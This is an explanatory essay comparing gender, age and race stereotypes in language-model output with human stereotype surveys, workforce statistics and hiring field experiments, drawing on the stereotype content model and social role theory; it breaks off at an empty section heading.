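# How Closely Demographic Stereotypes in Language Models Match Human Stereotypes

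## What it means for a model to match a human stereotype

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. People use these models to draft references, suggest careers and screen job applicants, and the output often varies with the gender, race, age, disability, region or dialect of the person concerned. Social psychologists have long measured similar differences in how people see one another, and a growing number of studies compare those differences with the ones in model output.

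*Acmite* (2026), which presents a method for reducing gender bias in language models, includes a small example. A model is prompted to continue a story in which a woman and a man with identical interview scores compete for one team-lead job. In the unmodified model's continuation, the hiring committee holds one more interview, where the woman shows "exceptional creativity" and the man "strong analytical skills", and then hires the woman. Neither trait came from the prompt. The analytical man is a familiar stereotype, but the creative woman is less clearly one, and choosing a woman as leader runs against the usual expectation.

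A case like this raises the questions of whether the model's answer follows the stereotypes that people hold and whether the model learned those stereotypes from text that people wrote.

A single response cannot show whether a model matches a human stereotype, because models' choices between similar candidates depend heavily on irrelevant features of the prompt. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, chose the woman in only 54.8% of pairs of a woman and a man, but it chose the candidate in its preferred position on the page 92.8% of the time. Careful experiments therefore vary the order of the candidates and repeat the question many times. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) show each model two résumés in random order, ask it to reply "1" or "2", and repeat this for 70,800 pairs. Many such tests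 also force the model to choose between candidates whom a fair judge might rate equally. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) allowed models to abstain when two candidates were equally qualified, but when demographic information was included, most of the models still picked one in more than 10% of cases.

### Stereotype, prejudice and discrimination

In *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping*, a chapter in Noba's open textbook, the Princeton psychologist Susan Fiske distinguishes stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination, which people conflate in everyday speech. A stereotype is a belief about people based only on their group membership, prejudice is an evaluation or emotion on the same basis, and discrimination is behaviour that helps or harms people on that basis. Fiske gives the example of Margaret, who is 80 and runs half-marathons. Someone who assumes she is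 frail is stereotyping her. Someone who thinks badly of her because they dislike old people in general is prejudiced, and friends who leave her out of a holiday because they fear she will walk too slowly are discriminating. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, an earlier version of the chapter, on Pressbooks, describes people who dislike a group while knowing nothing about it, not even a stereotype.

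Research on language models needs to define a stereotype as a belief about what members of a social group are typically like, whether or not the belief is accurate. This is wider than the sense in Fiske's chapter, which at one point treats stereotypes as incorrect by definition. For example, most nurses are women, but a model that assumes a particular nurse is a woman is still applying a belief about the group to an individual. *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?* points out that accuracy does not make such a belief harmless.

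Researchers can observe only a model's output. A stereotype in a model is a regular pattern in how it describes groups, and discrimination is a regular pattern in whom it favours when it makes a choice. Prejudice has no obvious counterpart that researchers could measure in the same way. The distinction between stereotype and discrimination matters for the team-lead story, where the description and the decision did not match.

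### How a model acquires its habits

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of text across a very large collection of human writing, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If a user asks it which of two applicants to hire, it may answer or continue with a third applicant's résumé.

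Post-training is everything that developers do next to turn the base model into an assistant. They train it on chosen examples of good answers and on judgements about which answers people prefer. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind that most people use. One post-training collection for Olmo 3, a model with fully public training data, holds about 2.15 million examples, and Wang and colleagues count 110,295 of them in its safety portion. An instruction-tuned model's treatment of a group may reflect the original text, the later examples, or both, so many studies test both a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

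### Which humans, and which data

Researchers compare models with at least three kinds of human data. Belief data come from surveys that ask people what a group is like, or what they think others in their society believe about it. Workforce data are official figures on which groups hold which jobs. Employer data are records of how employers responded to matched applicants from different groups. Most employer data come from correspondence studies, field experiments in which researchers send fictitious applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the applicant's name.

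People's beliefs about who does a job can differ widely from official statistics, as they do for waiters. *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms* (Garnham, Doehren and Gygax, 2015) compared survey estimates of the share of women in many roles with British statistics. Respondents estimated that 45% of waiters were women, while the official figure was 75%. (The paper's sentence on waiters could be read as giving shares of men, but its ratios elsewhere are shares of women.) The word itself may explain part of the error, since at least one dictionary defines a waiter as a man. In Sweden, women make up about 60% of waiting staff. *Gender discrimination in hiring* (Ahmed, Granberg and Khanna, 2021) analysed 497 fictitious applications for such jobs there and found that 34.7% of the women's and 31.3% of the men's received a positive response, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

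British respondents thought waiting tables was evenly split between men and women, while official figures in both Britain and Sweden show that most waiters are women, and Swedish employers showed no clear preference for either. These findings come from two countries and different years, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a model can match one measure without matching another. If three in four waiters in a model's stories were women, the model would match the British workforce but not what British respondents believed about it.

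The three kinds of data are nonetheless related. A correlation measures how closely two sets of figures follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Garnham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.755 between estimated and official shares of women across 290 roles, and 0.849 across the 205 roles with sound official figures. In the United States, *Gender representation begets gender representation* (Lourenco, Novick and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.891 across 60 occupations. Employers' choices are also related to the gender mix of occupations. *Gender Composition Predicts Gender Bias* (Galos and Coppock, 2023) reanalysed more than 70 experiments and found that women applicants did better, relative to men, in occupations with more women. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) pooled 243,202 fictitious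 American applications and found no significant gender gap overall, but the gender mix of the occupation again predicted the bias.

People are worse at guessing what employers do. In a forecasting survey by Michael Schaerer and colleagues, scientists and members of the public overestimated how much employers still favoured men. In the field experiments the team had collected, the preference for men in mixed and typically male jobs had disappeared from 2009 onwards and, if anything, slightly reversed.

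Many studies of models nevertheless use workforce data in place of data on people's beliefs, because official figures are free and cover hundreds of jobs. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) labels an occupation "female-stereotype" when at least 60% of its workers are women. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) counts a generated picture as stereotypical when the gender it shows is the majority in that job in American labour statistics. This method works for registered nurses, 87.3% of whom are women, but it would label waiting tables in Britain as female, even though people judged that job to be slightly more male than female.

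The stereotypes in human writing can differ from those people express in surveys. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) placed 2,986 occupations and social roles on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male), using word patterns in Google News, pictures in Google Images and the opinions of 2,500 people. The news scores predicted people's opinions well, but on average they were 0.084 closer to the female end than those opinions, while the image scores were 0.025 closer to the male end. A model that reproduced the word patterns in news text perfectly would therefore still not match people's survey answers.

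### Four senses of matching

Even with the human data settled, "match" can mean several things. The weakest sense is agreement in direction. For example, people think of carpenters as mostly men, and the model's output also portrays them that way. A stricter sense is agreement in rank order, where the model ranks a list of groups or jobs in the same order as people do. Agreement in size requires the differences between groups to be as large in the model's output as in people's judgments. Agreement in structure concerns several traits at once, and requires the model to give each group the same combination of high and low scores as people do.

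Researchers most often report a correlation, which measures how closely a model's ratings follow a straight-line relationship with people's ratings, but not whether the ratings are the same size. Suppose people rate three groups 2, 3 and 4 for competence, and a model rates them 1, 3 and 5. The correlation is exactly 1, because the model's rating rises by two points each time people's rating rises by one. Yet the gap between the lowest and highest groups has doubled, from two points to four. A second model that rated the groups 3, 4 and 5 would also have a correlation of 1. Its gaps would match people's, but it would rate every group one point higher than people do.

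In the British comparison, the official shares of women ranged from 0 to 100%, while the average estimates ranged from 15% to 84%. People knew the order well but understated the extremes, perhaps because they avoided the ends of the answer scale. A model that matched the official shares exactly would therefore exaggerate what people believe.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found a larger discrepancy in models. They asked ten models, released in 2024 and early 2025, to begin stories about a character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred the character's gender from the name. They compared rank orders using Kendall's tau, which is the proportion of occupation pairs that two lists order the same way minus the proportion they order differently. Against human ratings of how male or female each job seems, tau ranged from 0.46 to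 0.74 across models, which means agreement on roughly 73% to 87% of pairs. Against American workforce data, it was lower for every model, ranging from 0.34 to 0.66.

The models' share of men, however, was 19 to 35 percentage points below the human ratings. Jobs that people saw as neutral or slightly male, such as lawyer, often came out mostly female, so the models got even the direction wrong for these jobs. The human ratings date from 2003 and beliefs may have shifted since, but that cannot explain the whole gap, because the models' share of men was also 14 to 29 points below recent workforce figures. Chen and colleagues' models would appear to follow human stereotypes fairly closely if judged only by tau, but to have overturned them if judged only by the average share of men.

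A model can match people's average rating of a group but miss the structure of their stereotype. Fiske and colleagues' theory sorts stereotypes by warmth (how friendly and trustworthy a group's intentions seem) and competence (how able the group seems to act on them). Older people are typically rated warm but less competent. If people gave them 4 for warmth and 2 for competence and a model gave them 3 for both, the averages would be identical, but the model's ratings would not show the difference between warmth and competence.

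### Measuring size in hiring

Studies of hiring usually express the size of the difference between two groups as a discrimination ratio, one group's rate of positive responses divided by the comparison group's. If employers call back 20 of every 100 applicants from one group and 25 of every 100 from another, the ratio is 20/25, or 0.8. Researchers often take the ratio's natural logarithm, which is zero when the rates are equal and only changes sign when the groups are swapped. In this example it is about −0.22, and swapping the groups gives 25/20, or 1.25, with a logarithm of about +0.22. For the Swedish waiting jobs, the ratio of women's to men's response rates is 34.7/31.3, or 1.11, with a logarithm of about 0.10.

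The ratio leaves out how common callbacks are. Rates of 4 and 5 per 100 also give 0.8, though the gap is only one callback per 100 applicants. Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of the ratio to put models and employers on one scale, but the choices differ in kind. An employer in a correspondence study can call back everyone or no one, whereas the models must pick one of two candidates. In that forced choice, a ratio of 0.8 means the model picks the disadvantaged candidate about 44 times in 100 and the other 56 times.

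### The inheritance hypothesis

None of these measures can show where a model's pattern came from. According to the inheritance hypothesis, models learned their demographic biases from regularities in human-written text. If writers pair "nurse" with "she" more often than with "he", a model trained to predict their sentences will predict them better if it learns the pairing, and the same association may later affect its output when someone asks it to suggest a career or choose an applicant. If the hypothesis is right, the bias should already exist in the base model, and different training text should produce a different bias. Developers could introduce the same pattern during post-training, so resemblance to a human survey supports the hypothesis less than it appears to. A lack of resemblance does not refute the hypothesis, because post-training might hide or reverse a bias the model had learned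 from text.

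## What Fiske, Cuddy and Glick's theory predicts about groups and jobs

To check whether a language model's biases have the same structure as people's, researchers need an account of that structure. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, by Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, set out the best-known one, the stereotype content model, in 2002. Social psychologists at the time mostly thought of prejudice as plain dislike, which would lead people to rate an unpopular group badly on every trait. A 1933 study had recorded the adjectives that Princeton students applied to ethnic groups, and several repeats of it had tracked the content of stereotypes over decades, but this work had no theory to explain that content.

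Fiske and colleagues chose warmth and competence because people meeting a stranger need to know whether the stranger means well and is able to act on it. The theory makes four claims:

- People tell groups apart on both dimensions, rather than on one scale from good to bad.
- Many groups have mixed stereotypes, high on one dimension and low on the other.
- People think a group competent if they believe it has high status, and cold if they believe it competes with them.
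- Each combination goes with its own emotion. People admire groups that seem both warm and competent, pity those that seem warm but incompetent, envy those that seem competent but cold, and feel contempt for those that seem neither.

The theory links status to competence because people commonly assume that others end up in the positions they deserve. If many members of a group have prestigious jobs, people can easily conclude that the group is competent. Groups can compete for other resources as well as for jobs. Fiske and colleagues count welfare recipients as competitors because many people believe they use up resources that others could have had.

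The theory predicts that mixed stereotypes are common because they help to justify inequality. If people see older people as kind but incapable, they have a reason not to give them power, and calling them kind rewards them for not demanding it. Seeing a successful minority as clever but cold explains its success and makes resenting it seem reasonable. Praise is therefore poor evidence that prejudice is absent. A language model that calls older people sweet and patient may be reproducing part of a stereotype that also portrays them as incompetent.

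### What the surveys found

Fiske and colleagues tested these claims on nine American samples. In the first study, 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts rated 23 groups from 1 to 5 on traits such as "intelligent" and "sincere". To reduce the pressure to give acceptable answers, the questions began "As viewed by society", and the instructions said that the researchers were not interested in participants' personal beliefs. The results therefore record participants' beliefs about their society's views, so the closest equivalent for a language model is a question about society's view rather than the model's own.

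In the second study, 148 students rated 25 groups, which other participants had named in a pilot survey. The researchers dropped one group, drug dealers, whose warmth score was far below all the others. They then used cluster analysis to put groups with similar scores together. Another 55 students rated how society's view of each group made their own group feel.

| Groups in the cluster | Competence | Warmth | Predicted emotion | Strongest emotion |
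|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians, middle-class people, students, White people, women | 3.78 | 3.79 | Admiration (2.72) | Admiration (2.72) |
| Asians, educated people, Jews, men, professionals, rich people | 4.29 | 3.23 | Envy (2.58) | Admiration (2.82) |
| Disabled people, elderly people, people with intellectual disabilities | 2.28 | 3.73 | Pity (3.66) | Pity (3.66) |
| Homeless people, poor people, welfare recipients | 1.97 | 2.42 | Contempt (2.50) | Pity (3.39) |
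| Black people, blue-collar workers, gay men, Hispanics, Muslims, Native Americans, young people | 3.16 | 3.14 | None | Admiration (2.06) |

Two of the five clusters are clearly mixed, and they hold nine of the 24 groups, so mixed stereotypes were common but not the majority. The pitied cluster fits the theory better than the envied one. The envied groups, which should be seen as cold under the theory, scored 3.23 for warmth, which is above the midpoint of the scale and about the same as the middle cluster. They seem cold mainly by comparison with their own high competence. The emotions also matched the theory only partly. Envy and contempt were each highest for the expected cluster, but participants reported more admiration than envy for the competent groups and more pity than contempt for the poor.

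Some groups in the middle cluster may include subgroups that people stereotype more sharply. In the first study, students rated Black professionals 0.55 points more competent than warm, and in both samples Black professionals clustered with Asians and rich people. Poor Black people fell into the lowest cluster, alongside poor White people. Ratings of "Black people" may therefore average over the two subgroups. Ratings of women were similarly split, with students rating housewives 1.48 points warmer than competent and businesswomen 0.90 points more competent than warm. Women in general scored high on both. This may partly reflect favouritism towards their own group, since 111 of the 148 students in the second study were women, although the men in the sample placed women no differently.

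In every study, the groups' average scores for status and competence had a correlation of 0.97 or 0.98, so high that the two sets of questions may have measured the same thing. Fiske and colleagues reply that people could have seen high-status groups as undeserving frauds, and that the correlation stayed at 0.98 after they removed education from the status questions. Competition predicted warmth less strongly, with correlations of −0.68 and −0.53 in the two samples of the first study and −0.64 in the second. Within individual participants' answers, the average correlations were only −0.11 to −0.36. All these results are correlations, so they cannot show that status and competition cause the stereotypes.

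Five more samples, ranging from students in Colorado to retirees in Florida and Illinois, rated six groups each and produced much the same pattern. Most participants in all the studies were White. But in the largest samples, only 8% of 280 statistical comparisons showed a difference by participants' gender and ethnicity, as one would expect if people were reporting a shared view.

### Older people and working mothers

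Older people are the clearest example of a group with a mixed stereotype. In *This Old Stereotype*, Cuddy, Norton and Fiske (2005) report that Americans rated them 3.78 for warmth, higher than 96% of other groups, and 2.63 for competence, lower than 78%. Students in Belgium, Costa Rica, Hong Kong, Israel, Japan and South Korea gave similar ratings, averaging 3.49 for warmth and 2.53 for competence. The pattern held in the three East Asian samples despite the region's tradition of respect for elders.

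The same paper describes an experiment on whether a person can avoid the stereotype by acting against it. Fifty-five Princeton students read about George, a 71-year-old retired plumber. In one version, George lost his keys and his wife had to remind him where they were. In another, he prided himself on his memory and eventually found them himself. A third version didn't mention the keys. On a scale from 1 to 9, students rated the forgetful George warmest, at 7.47, compared with 6.85 for the George who was proud of his memory and 6.59 for the George in the third version. They rated all three about equally competent. Cuddy and colleagues conclude that people who confirm the negative half of a stereotype are credited with more of the positive half, and that contradicting the negative half doesn't improve how they are seen.

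The evidence for this is thin. Even the George with the good memory spent half an hour looking for his keys, so he was not a clear example of competence. The statistics also appear to contain an error. The paper gives a test statistic of 5.03 for the difference in warmth between the forgetful and the proud George, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 1.8, just short of the conventional threshold for significance of about 2. The difference between the forgetful George and the third version passes that threshold.

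According to the same paper, earlier work by Cuddy, Fiske and Peter Glick found that people see career women as competent but not very warm, and see them as warmer but less competent once they become mothers. Under the theory, this would be because people then see them as less competitive and lower in status.

### From stereotypes to behaviour

Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, describe an extension of the theory called the BIAS map ("behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes"). It covers how people treat groups, which the 2002 surveys did not measure. The map classifies behaviour as helpful or harmful, and as active or passive. It predicts that warmth determines active behaviour, so people help groups they consider warm and attack those they consider cold. Competence determines passive behaviour, so people cooperate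 with groups they consider competent and neglect or exclude those they consider incompetent.

The map therefore predicts mixed treatment for groups with mixed stereotypes. For example, it predicts that people will help older people but also exclude them. The 2005 paper summarises preliminary results from a representative American sample that fit this pattern. People reported more helping of groups that seemed warm and less exclusion of groups that seemed competent.

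In the BIAS map, emotions connect beliefs to behaviour. People pity a group because they consider it warm and incompetent, and the pity leads them to help it. With language models, researchers can compare only the first and last of these steps, using how a model describes a group and the choices it makes that affect the group.

The map describes how people treat groups in general, so applying it to hiring requires some interpretation. Hiring someone seems closer to cooperating with them than to helping them. If so, competence should matter more than warmth in hiring, and groups seen as competent should have an advantage in every kind of job.

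### The assumption about jobs

The predictions differ if the outcome depends on the job, but they then require a two-part assumption that the 2002 theory does not contain. The first part is that people think different jobs require different amounts of warmth and competence, and the second is that they judge applicants by how well the stereotype of their group fits the job. Koenig and Eagly, in *Evidence for the Social Role Theory of Stereotype Content* (2014), endorse a version of the second part, which they call role incongruity. They argue that a mismatch between a group's stereotype and the demands of a role produces prejudice against members of the group who try to enter that role.

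Koenig and Eagly also provide evidence for the first part. They asked 48 students to rate how much six broad kinds of work require various traits, on a scale from 1 to 7. Helping and teaching people scored 6.14 for traits such as kindness and 4.53 for traits such as confidence and intelligence. The corresponding scores were 4.46 and 5.82 for starting projects and leading people, and 3.34 and 5.13 for working with ideas.

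Most other studies measure how people see those who already do a job, which is not quite the same as what the job requires. Smithsonian Magazine's *Americans Think Scientists Know What They're Talking About, They Don't Trust Them* describes a survey by Princeton researchers that covered 42 common jobs. Live Science's *Americans Respect (But Don't Always Trust) Scientists* reports that respondents saw doctors, nurses and teachers as both warm and competent. They saw lawyers, engineers, accountants and scientists as competent but less warm, and dishwashers and garbage collectors as neither warm nor competent.

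In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (2025), Bai, Griffiths and Fiske used similar ratings to choose jobs for a hiring experiment. Doctors have high status and need a lot of trust, lawyers have high status but need less trust, childcare aides have low status but need a lot of trust, and garbage collectors have low status and need little trust. Janitors belong in the same group as garbage collectors, since participants treated custodians as similar to dishwashers.

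Some placements vary between studies. COMPASS's *Is cold but competent a problem in science communication* describes a slide from a talk by Fiske that puts childcare workers in the warm and competent group with doctors. The disagreement may come from treating status as a stand-in for competence. Childcare pays badly, but people may still think it takes skill. A study that uses childcare as its example of a job needing only warmth should check that its participants agree.

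### How much warmth has to count

The survey scores give a rough idea of which groups should gain from a job that needs warmth. Suppose an employer knows nothing about two applicants except the stereotypes of their groups, and gives warmth a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

score = *w* × warmth + (1 − *w*) × competence

The weight on warmth, *w*, would be near 0 for a lawyer, near 1 for a childcare aide, and somewhere between for a doctor. The cluster that contains older and disabled people is rated 0.50 points higher on warmth and 2.01 points lower on competence than the cluster that contains men and Asians. The two clusters' overall scores are equal when 0.50*w* = 2.01(1 − *w*), which gives a *w* of about 0.80. An older applicant would therefore score higher only if warmth counted more than about four times as much as competence.

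Women's cluster is 0.56 points warmer than men's and 0.51 points less competent, so the two score equally when *w* is about 0.48. If employers think this way, they should prefer women for some kinds of jobs and men for others, but disfavor older and disabled people for nearly all jobs.

The calculation uses cluster averages rather than scores for individual groups, and it gives warmth and competence equal weight, though nobody has shown that they matter equally. It also assumes that more of a trait is always better. Employers might instead want people whose traits match the job, and turn down someone who seems too competent to stay long in a cleaning job. If more is always better, stereotypes should matter little for janitors, because the job seems to need neither trait. But groups that people consider neither warm nor competent would have an advantage there if employers look for a match.

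### Predictions for six groups

The table lists the sources' statements about each group and what they imply for jobs. Everything in the last column follows from the "more is better" version of the job-fit assumption, not directly from the 2002 theory.

| Group and comparison | Stated stereotype | Source | Derived prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | High on both but warmer than competent; men more competent than warm | Fiske and colleagues | Advantage for childcare aide; disadvantage for lawyer or engineer; little difference for doctor |
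| Working mothers, compared with other career women | Warmer and less competent | Cuddy and colleagues (2005) | Disadvantage for lawyer; smaller disadvantage or an advantage for childcare aide |
| Older people, compared with younger | Warm and incompetent | Cuddy and colleagues (2005) | Large disadvantage for lawyer or doctor; little or none for childcare aide |
| Asian Americans, compared with White Americans | Competent and less warm | Fiske and colleagues | Advantage for engineer or lawyer; disadvantage for childcare aide |
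| Black Americans, compared with White Americans | Middling overall; professionals competent, poor people low on both | Fiske and colleagues | Depends on signs of social class; smaller disadvantage for applicants with professional careers |
| Disabled people, compared with others | Warmer than competent; students put them in the warm cluster, other adults in the lowest one | Fiske and colleagues | Disadvantage for lawyer or doctor; unclear for childcare aide |

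The prediction for Black Americans is the least certain. UCLA Anderson Review's *Warmth vs. Competence* summarises a 2019 study by Joyce He and colleagues in which Black people are stereotyped as low, rather than middling, in both warmth and competence. That would imply a disadvantage in every job that needs either trait. A résumé also indicates class through schools and past employers, so two studies of the same racial group could get different results because their fictitious applicants had different careers.

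For most of these groups, the test is whether the size or direction of the preference changes with the job. A model that favoured women by the same margin for lawyers and childcare aides would be biased, but not in the pattern that job fit predicts. An average over many jobs could hide this pattern if a preference for women in caring jobs cancelled out a preference for men in others.

### Stereotypes that come from jobs

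According to social role theory, which Koenig and Eagly defend, much of the influence runs from jobs to stereotypes rather than from stereotypes to jobs. People notice that members of a group often do certain kinds of work, infer traits from that work, and apply those traits to the whole group. If people see women do most of the childcare, they conclude that women are nurturing. Koenig and Eagly think this is more plausible than learning stereotypes from status and competition. They argue that people can see behaviour but need considerable knowledge to understand relations between groups, and that even young children hold stereotypes.

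To test the theory, they first asked people in and around Chicago to name jobs in which particular groups were unusually common. The answers were fairly accurate. For the 14 groups the researchers could check against official figures, members were on average 1.93 times as common in the named jobs as in the workforce overall. Participants then rated the traits of the groups and of the jobs. Across three samples, the correlation between the warmth ratings of groups and of their typical jobs was 0.71 to 0.73. For a combined measure of competence and assertiveness, it was 0.87 to 0.90. When the researchers paired groups with jobs at random, the average correlations were close to zero.

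People might rate nursing as warm because they think of nurses as women, so Koenig and Eagly gave new participants lists of the tasks in each job without its title. The correlation for warmth fell to 0.54, while the one for competence stayed at about 0.8. Stereotypes about who holds a job may therefore explain part of the warmth result, though the researchers suggest that dry lists of tasks simply leave out the social side of a job. In a final experiment, they described groups as holding different jobs in the future, and participants' forecasts of the groups' stereotypes followed the new jobs more than the present stereotypes. This shows how people expect stereotypes to change, which may differ from how they actually change.

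If social role theory is even partly right, data on stereotypes and data on the workforce are not independent. The jobs a group holds shape stereotypes about it, and those stereotypes influence who seems suited to a job and therefore who gets it. He et al. found that occupations with more women were rated as warmer, which either process could produce. A language model could also reproduce the human stereotype indirectly. If it had learned from text only that most nurses are women and that nurses comfort people, it might describe women as warm without having been trained on any statement that they are.

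A model that agrees with both kinds of data therefore provides little evidence about which one it has followed. Cases where the two differ are more useful, such as British waiters, who are mostly women although people guess otherwise. Physically disabled people are another useful case, because Koenig and Eagly's participants could not agree on any typical jobs for them, yet Fiske and colleagues found a definite stereotype of them. If a model reproduces that stereotype, it is unlikely to be doing so because of a simple association between the group and particular jobs.

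### A rival set of dimensions

Both theories rest on studies in which the researchers chose the traits. Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016), in *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, objected that people asked only about warmth and competence cannot reveal that they care about something else. They had people judge how similar groups are to one another, then inferred from the answers which dimensions people were using. In seven studies with 4,451 participants, the main dimension was agency or socioeconomic success, which is close to competence and status. The next was whether a group's beliefs seem conservative or progressive. Warmth, which they call communion, did not appear as a separate dimension but depended on where a group stood on the other two.

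For hiring, the two models agree about status and competence but differ about warmth and beliefs. If people think of older applicants as conservative and employers look for a match in beliefs, older applicants should do better at a traditional firm than at one that presents itself as progressive, even if the two jobs need equal warmth. The stereotype content model doesn't predict this difference, but it does predict that older people's disadvantage will shrink as the job requires more warmth. Neither prediction comes from Koch and colleagues, who studied how people see groups rather than whom they hire.

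Fiske and colleagues had already accepted in 2002 that warmth and competence might not be the only dimensions. Supporters of the two models later worked together, and Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2020) narrowed the dispute to whether people spontaneously distinguish groups by beliefs or warmth. Fiske and Alex Koch also took part when Abele, Ellemers and colleagues compared five competing models of social judgment.

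Defenders of warmth argue that people use different dimensions for different purposes. Someone mapping the groups in a society may find status and politics most useful, while someone deciding whether to trust a stranger needs to know the stranger's intentions. Averaging may also make warmth hard to detect in similarity judgments. If people disagree about which groups are warm, their answers will partly cancel out, even if each person uses warmth all the time.

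A more recent synthesis, *Dimensions of Stereotypes About Groups*, keeps both sides' dimensions. It divides warmth into morality and friendliness, and competence into ability and assertiveness, and adds status and beliefs. It also reports that ratings of warmth and competence generally rise together, and that mixed stereotypes (high on one, low on the other) appear in particular circumstances, such as when people compare two unequal groups while trying to be fair to both. Koenig and Eagly also found no consistent tendency for warmer groups to seem less competent.

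The choice of task could therefore affect whether a language model appears to share human stereotypes. A model that rates two unequal groups side by side might produce more mixed stereotypes than one that rates each group separately, just as people might. If researchers offer a model only scales for warmth and competence, they can measure how closely it follows people on those scales, but they can't tell whether it would have sorted the groups by politics.

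## Whether warmth and competence predict whom employers call back

People may hold a stereotype and still ignore it when filling a real vacancy, so correspondence studies look at what employers do. Researchers send matched applications to real vacancies and count the positive responses, or callbacks. The signal of group membership is often a name, but it can be a line such as "treasurer in the gay and lesbian alliance". Because the researchers assign the signals at random, any difference in callback rates too large to be luck must come from the signal.

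Some researchers send each employer a matched pair of applications. Others send only one, which makes employers less likely to notice the experiment and lets researchers test more groups. Studies also differ in whether they count only interview invitations or any sign of interest. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, found that this choice of measure has little effect on the discrimination ratio.

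The method covers only the first stage of hiring and does not record employers' reasons. A name can suggest social class or country of birth as well as race. To learn whether stereotypes explain the callbacks, researchers have to measure the stereotypes separately.

### Ratings of names

In *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates* (2024), Gallo, Hausladen and colleagues collected callback rates from 21 studies in the United States and Canada, covering 592 signals. They then recruited 787 people in North America, who saw only the signals and rated them for warmth and competence from 0 to 100. About 86 people rated each name.

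In the eight studies that used names, names that seemed warm also tended to seem competent, with a pooled correlation of 0.78. Because the two ratings were so strongly correlated, Gallo and colleagues used principal component analysis to replace them with two new scores. The first is roughly the average of warmth and competence, or how favourably people see the name overall. The second is roughly the gap between the two, which is large when a name has a mixed stereotype.

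The overall score correlated positively with callbacks in all eight studies, with a pooled correlation of 0.33. But the size of the correlation varied widely, and about 83% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's correlation would probably fall, runs from −0.40 to 0.81, so employers in a new study could prefer the names people rate less favourably. Gallo and colleagues suggest that ratings could identify bias against particular groups without extensive field experiments, but this seems premature with an interval this wide.

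The second score did not significantly predict callbacks. Mixed stereotypes distinguish the stereotype content model from the older view of prejudice as plain dislike, so employers' responses to these names fit the older view about as well. But the test was weak, because few names had a large gap between warmth and competence.

The 2002 surveys found many more mixed stereotypes, probably because they included groups that Americans see in sharply mixed ways, such as older people, rich people and housewives. Names mainly signal race and gender, and the average ratings of Black and White names, and of men's and women's names, differed by only 2 to 7 points out of 100. Much of the variation must therefore be between names within the same group. If a name seems unfamiliar or lower-class, people may rate it lower on both warmth and competence. The 2002 surveys also asked how society views a group,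 while Gallo and colleagues asked what raters themselves thought. Gallo and colleagues did not test which of these differences matters.

### Other signals and types of job

Gallo and colleagues found no reliable link between ratings and callbacks in studies that signalled something other than race or gender through a name. Their model explained only 3.3% of the variation between those studies' results. Better-rated nationalities tended to get more callbacks, but for parenthood, wealth and sexuality the relationship was positive in some studies and negative in others, with the four studies of sexuality split evenly.

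Most of these studies used only a few signals, so a single unusual one could reverse the result. The signals also carry other information. For example, being treasurer of a gay and lesbian alliance suggests experience with money and an interest in activism as well as a sexual orientation. In the experiments that Lippens and colleagues pooled, applicants who mentioned such an organisation had a discrimination ratio of 0.65, while those who disclosed a same-sex orientation directly had a ratio of 1.06, though the second figure comes from only two experiments.

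Gallo and colleagues also explored whether the relationship depends on the job, as the job-fit assumption requires. Only two of the name studies covered enough kinds of job to check this. In one, with warmth held constant, competence correlated with callbacks at 0.83 for jobs that need more technical skill and at 0.48 for entry-level and sales jobs. Warmth went with more callbacks in entry-level jobs and fewer in technical ones. These results match what job fit predicts, but in the other study competence went with slightly fewer callbacks, especially in professional and technical jobs.

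Of the eight correlations in this analysis, only the 0.83 was statistically significant. The method also sorted jobs into two classes by looking for a difference in how ratings related to callbacks, so it's unsurprising that the classes differ. These results suggest a hypothesis that a larger study could test, but they can't confirm or refute job fit.

### Warmth seems to matter more than competence

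When Gallo and colleagues compared each rating with callbacks separately, warmth had a correlation of 0.34 and competence 0.26. The figure for competence may owe everything to its overlap with warmth. A regression can estimate what competence adds among names that seem equally warm. With standardised ratings, and the 0.78 correlation between them, the weight on competence is:

(0.26 − 0.34 × 0.78) / (1 − 0.78²) ≈ −0.01

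The corresponding weight on warmth is 0.35. This is only a rough calculation from pooled figures, but it suggests that employers did not favor applicants whose names seemed competent.

Two members of the same team had earlier reported a stronger result in *Predicting human behavior toward members of different social groups* (Jenkins, Karashchuk and colleagues, 2018). The paper began with a game in which 304 people each had $10 to share with a stranger about whom they knew one fact, such as an occupation or nationality. When each dollar given up provided one dollar to the recipient, players gave an average of $5.05 to a homeless person and $4.91 to an elderly person, but only $1.70 to a lawyer. Across 20 groups, players gave more to groups that people saw as warm and less to groups they saw as competent.

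The researchers then analyzed a Canadian correspondence study that had used 44 names. A separate sample of 119 people rated the names, and their ratings predicted callback rates better than chance, even for names left out when fitting the model. As in the game, warmth helped and competence hurt, and the effect of warmth was about three times as large. Jenkins and colleagues also found that ratings predicted which of 20 names got replies when prospective students asked American professors for mentoring.

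It is easy to understand why people would give less money to a lawyer, but employers have no obvious reason to avoid competent applicants. The BIAS map, read as a theory of hiring, implies that employers would favor them. The choice of names may explain the result, because the Canadian names came from only six ethnic categories. If employers often rejected one category whose names seemed competent, perhaps because they doubted the applicants' English, competence would appear to reduce callbacks even if no employer objected to it.

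### Telling employers that an applicant is warm or competent

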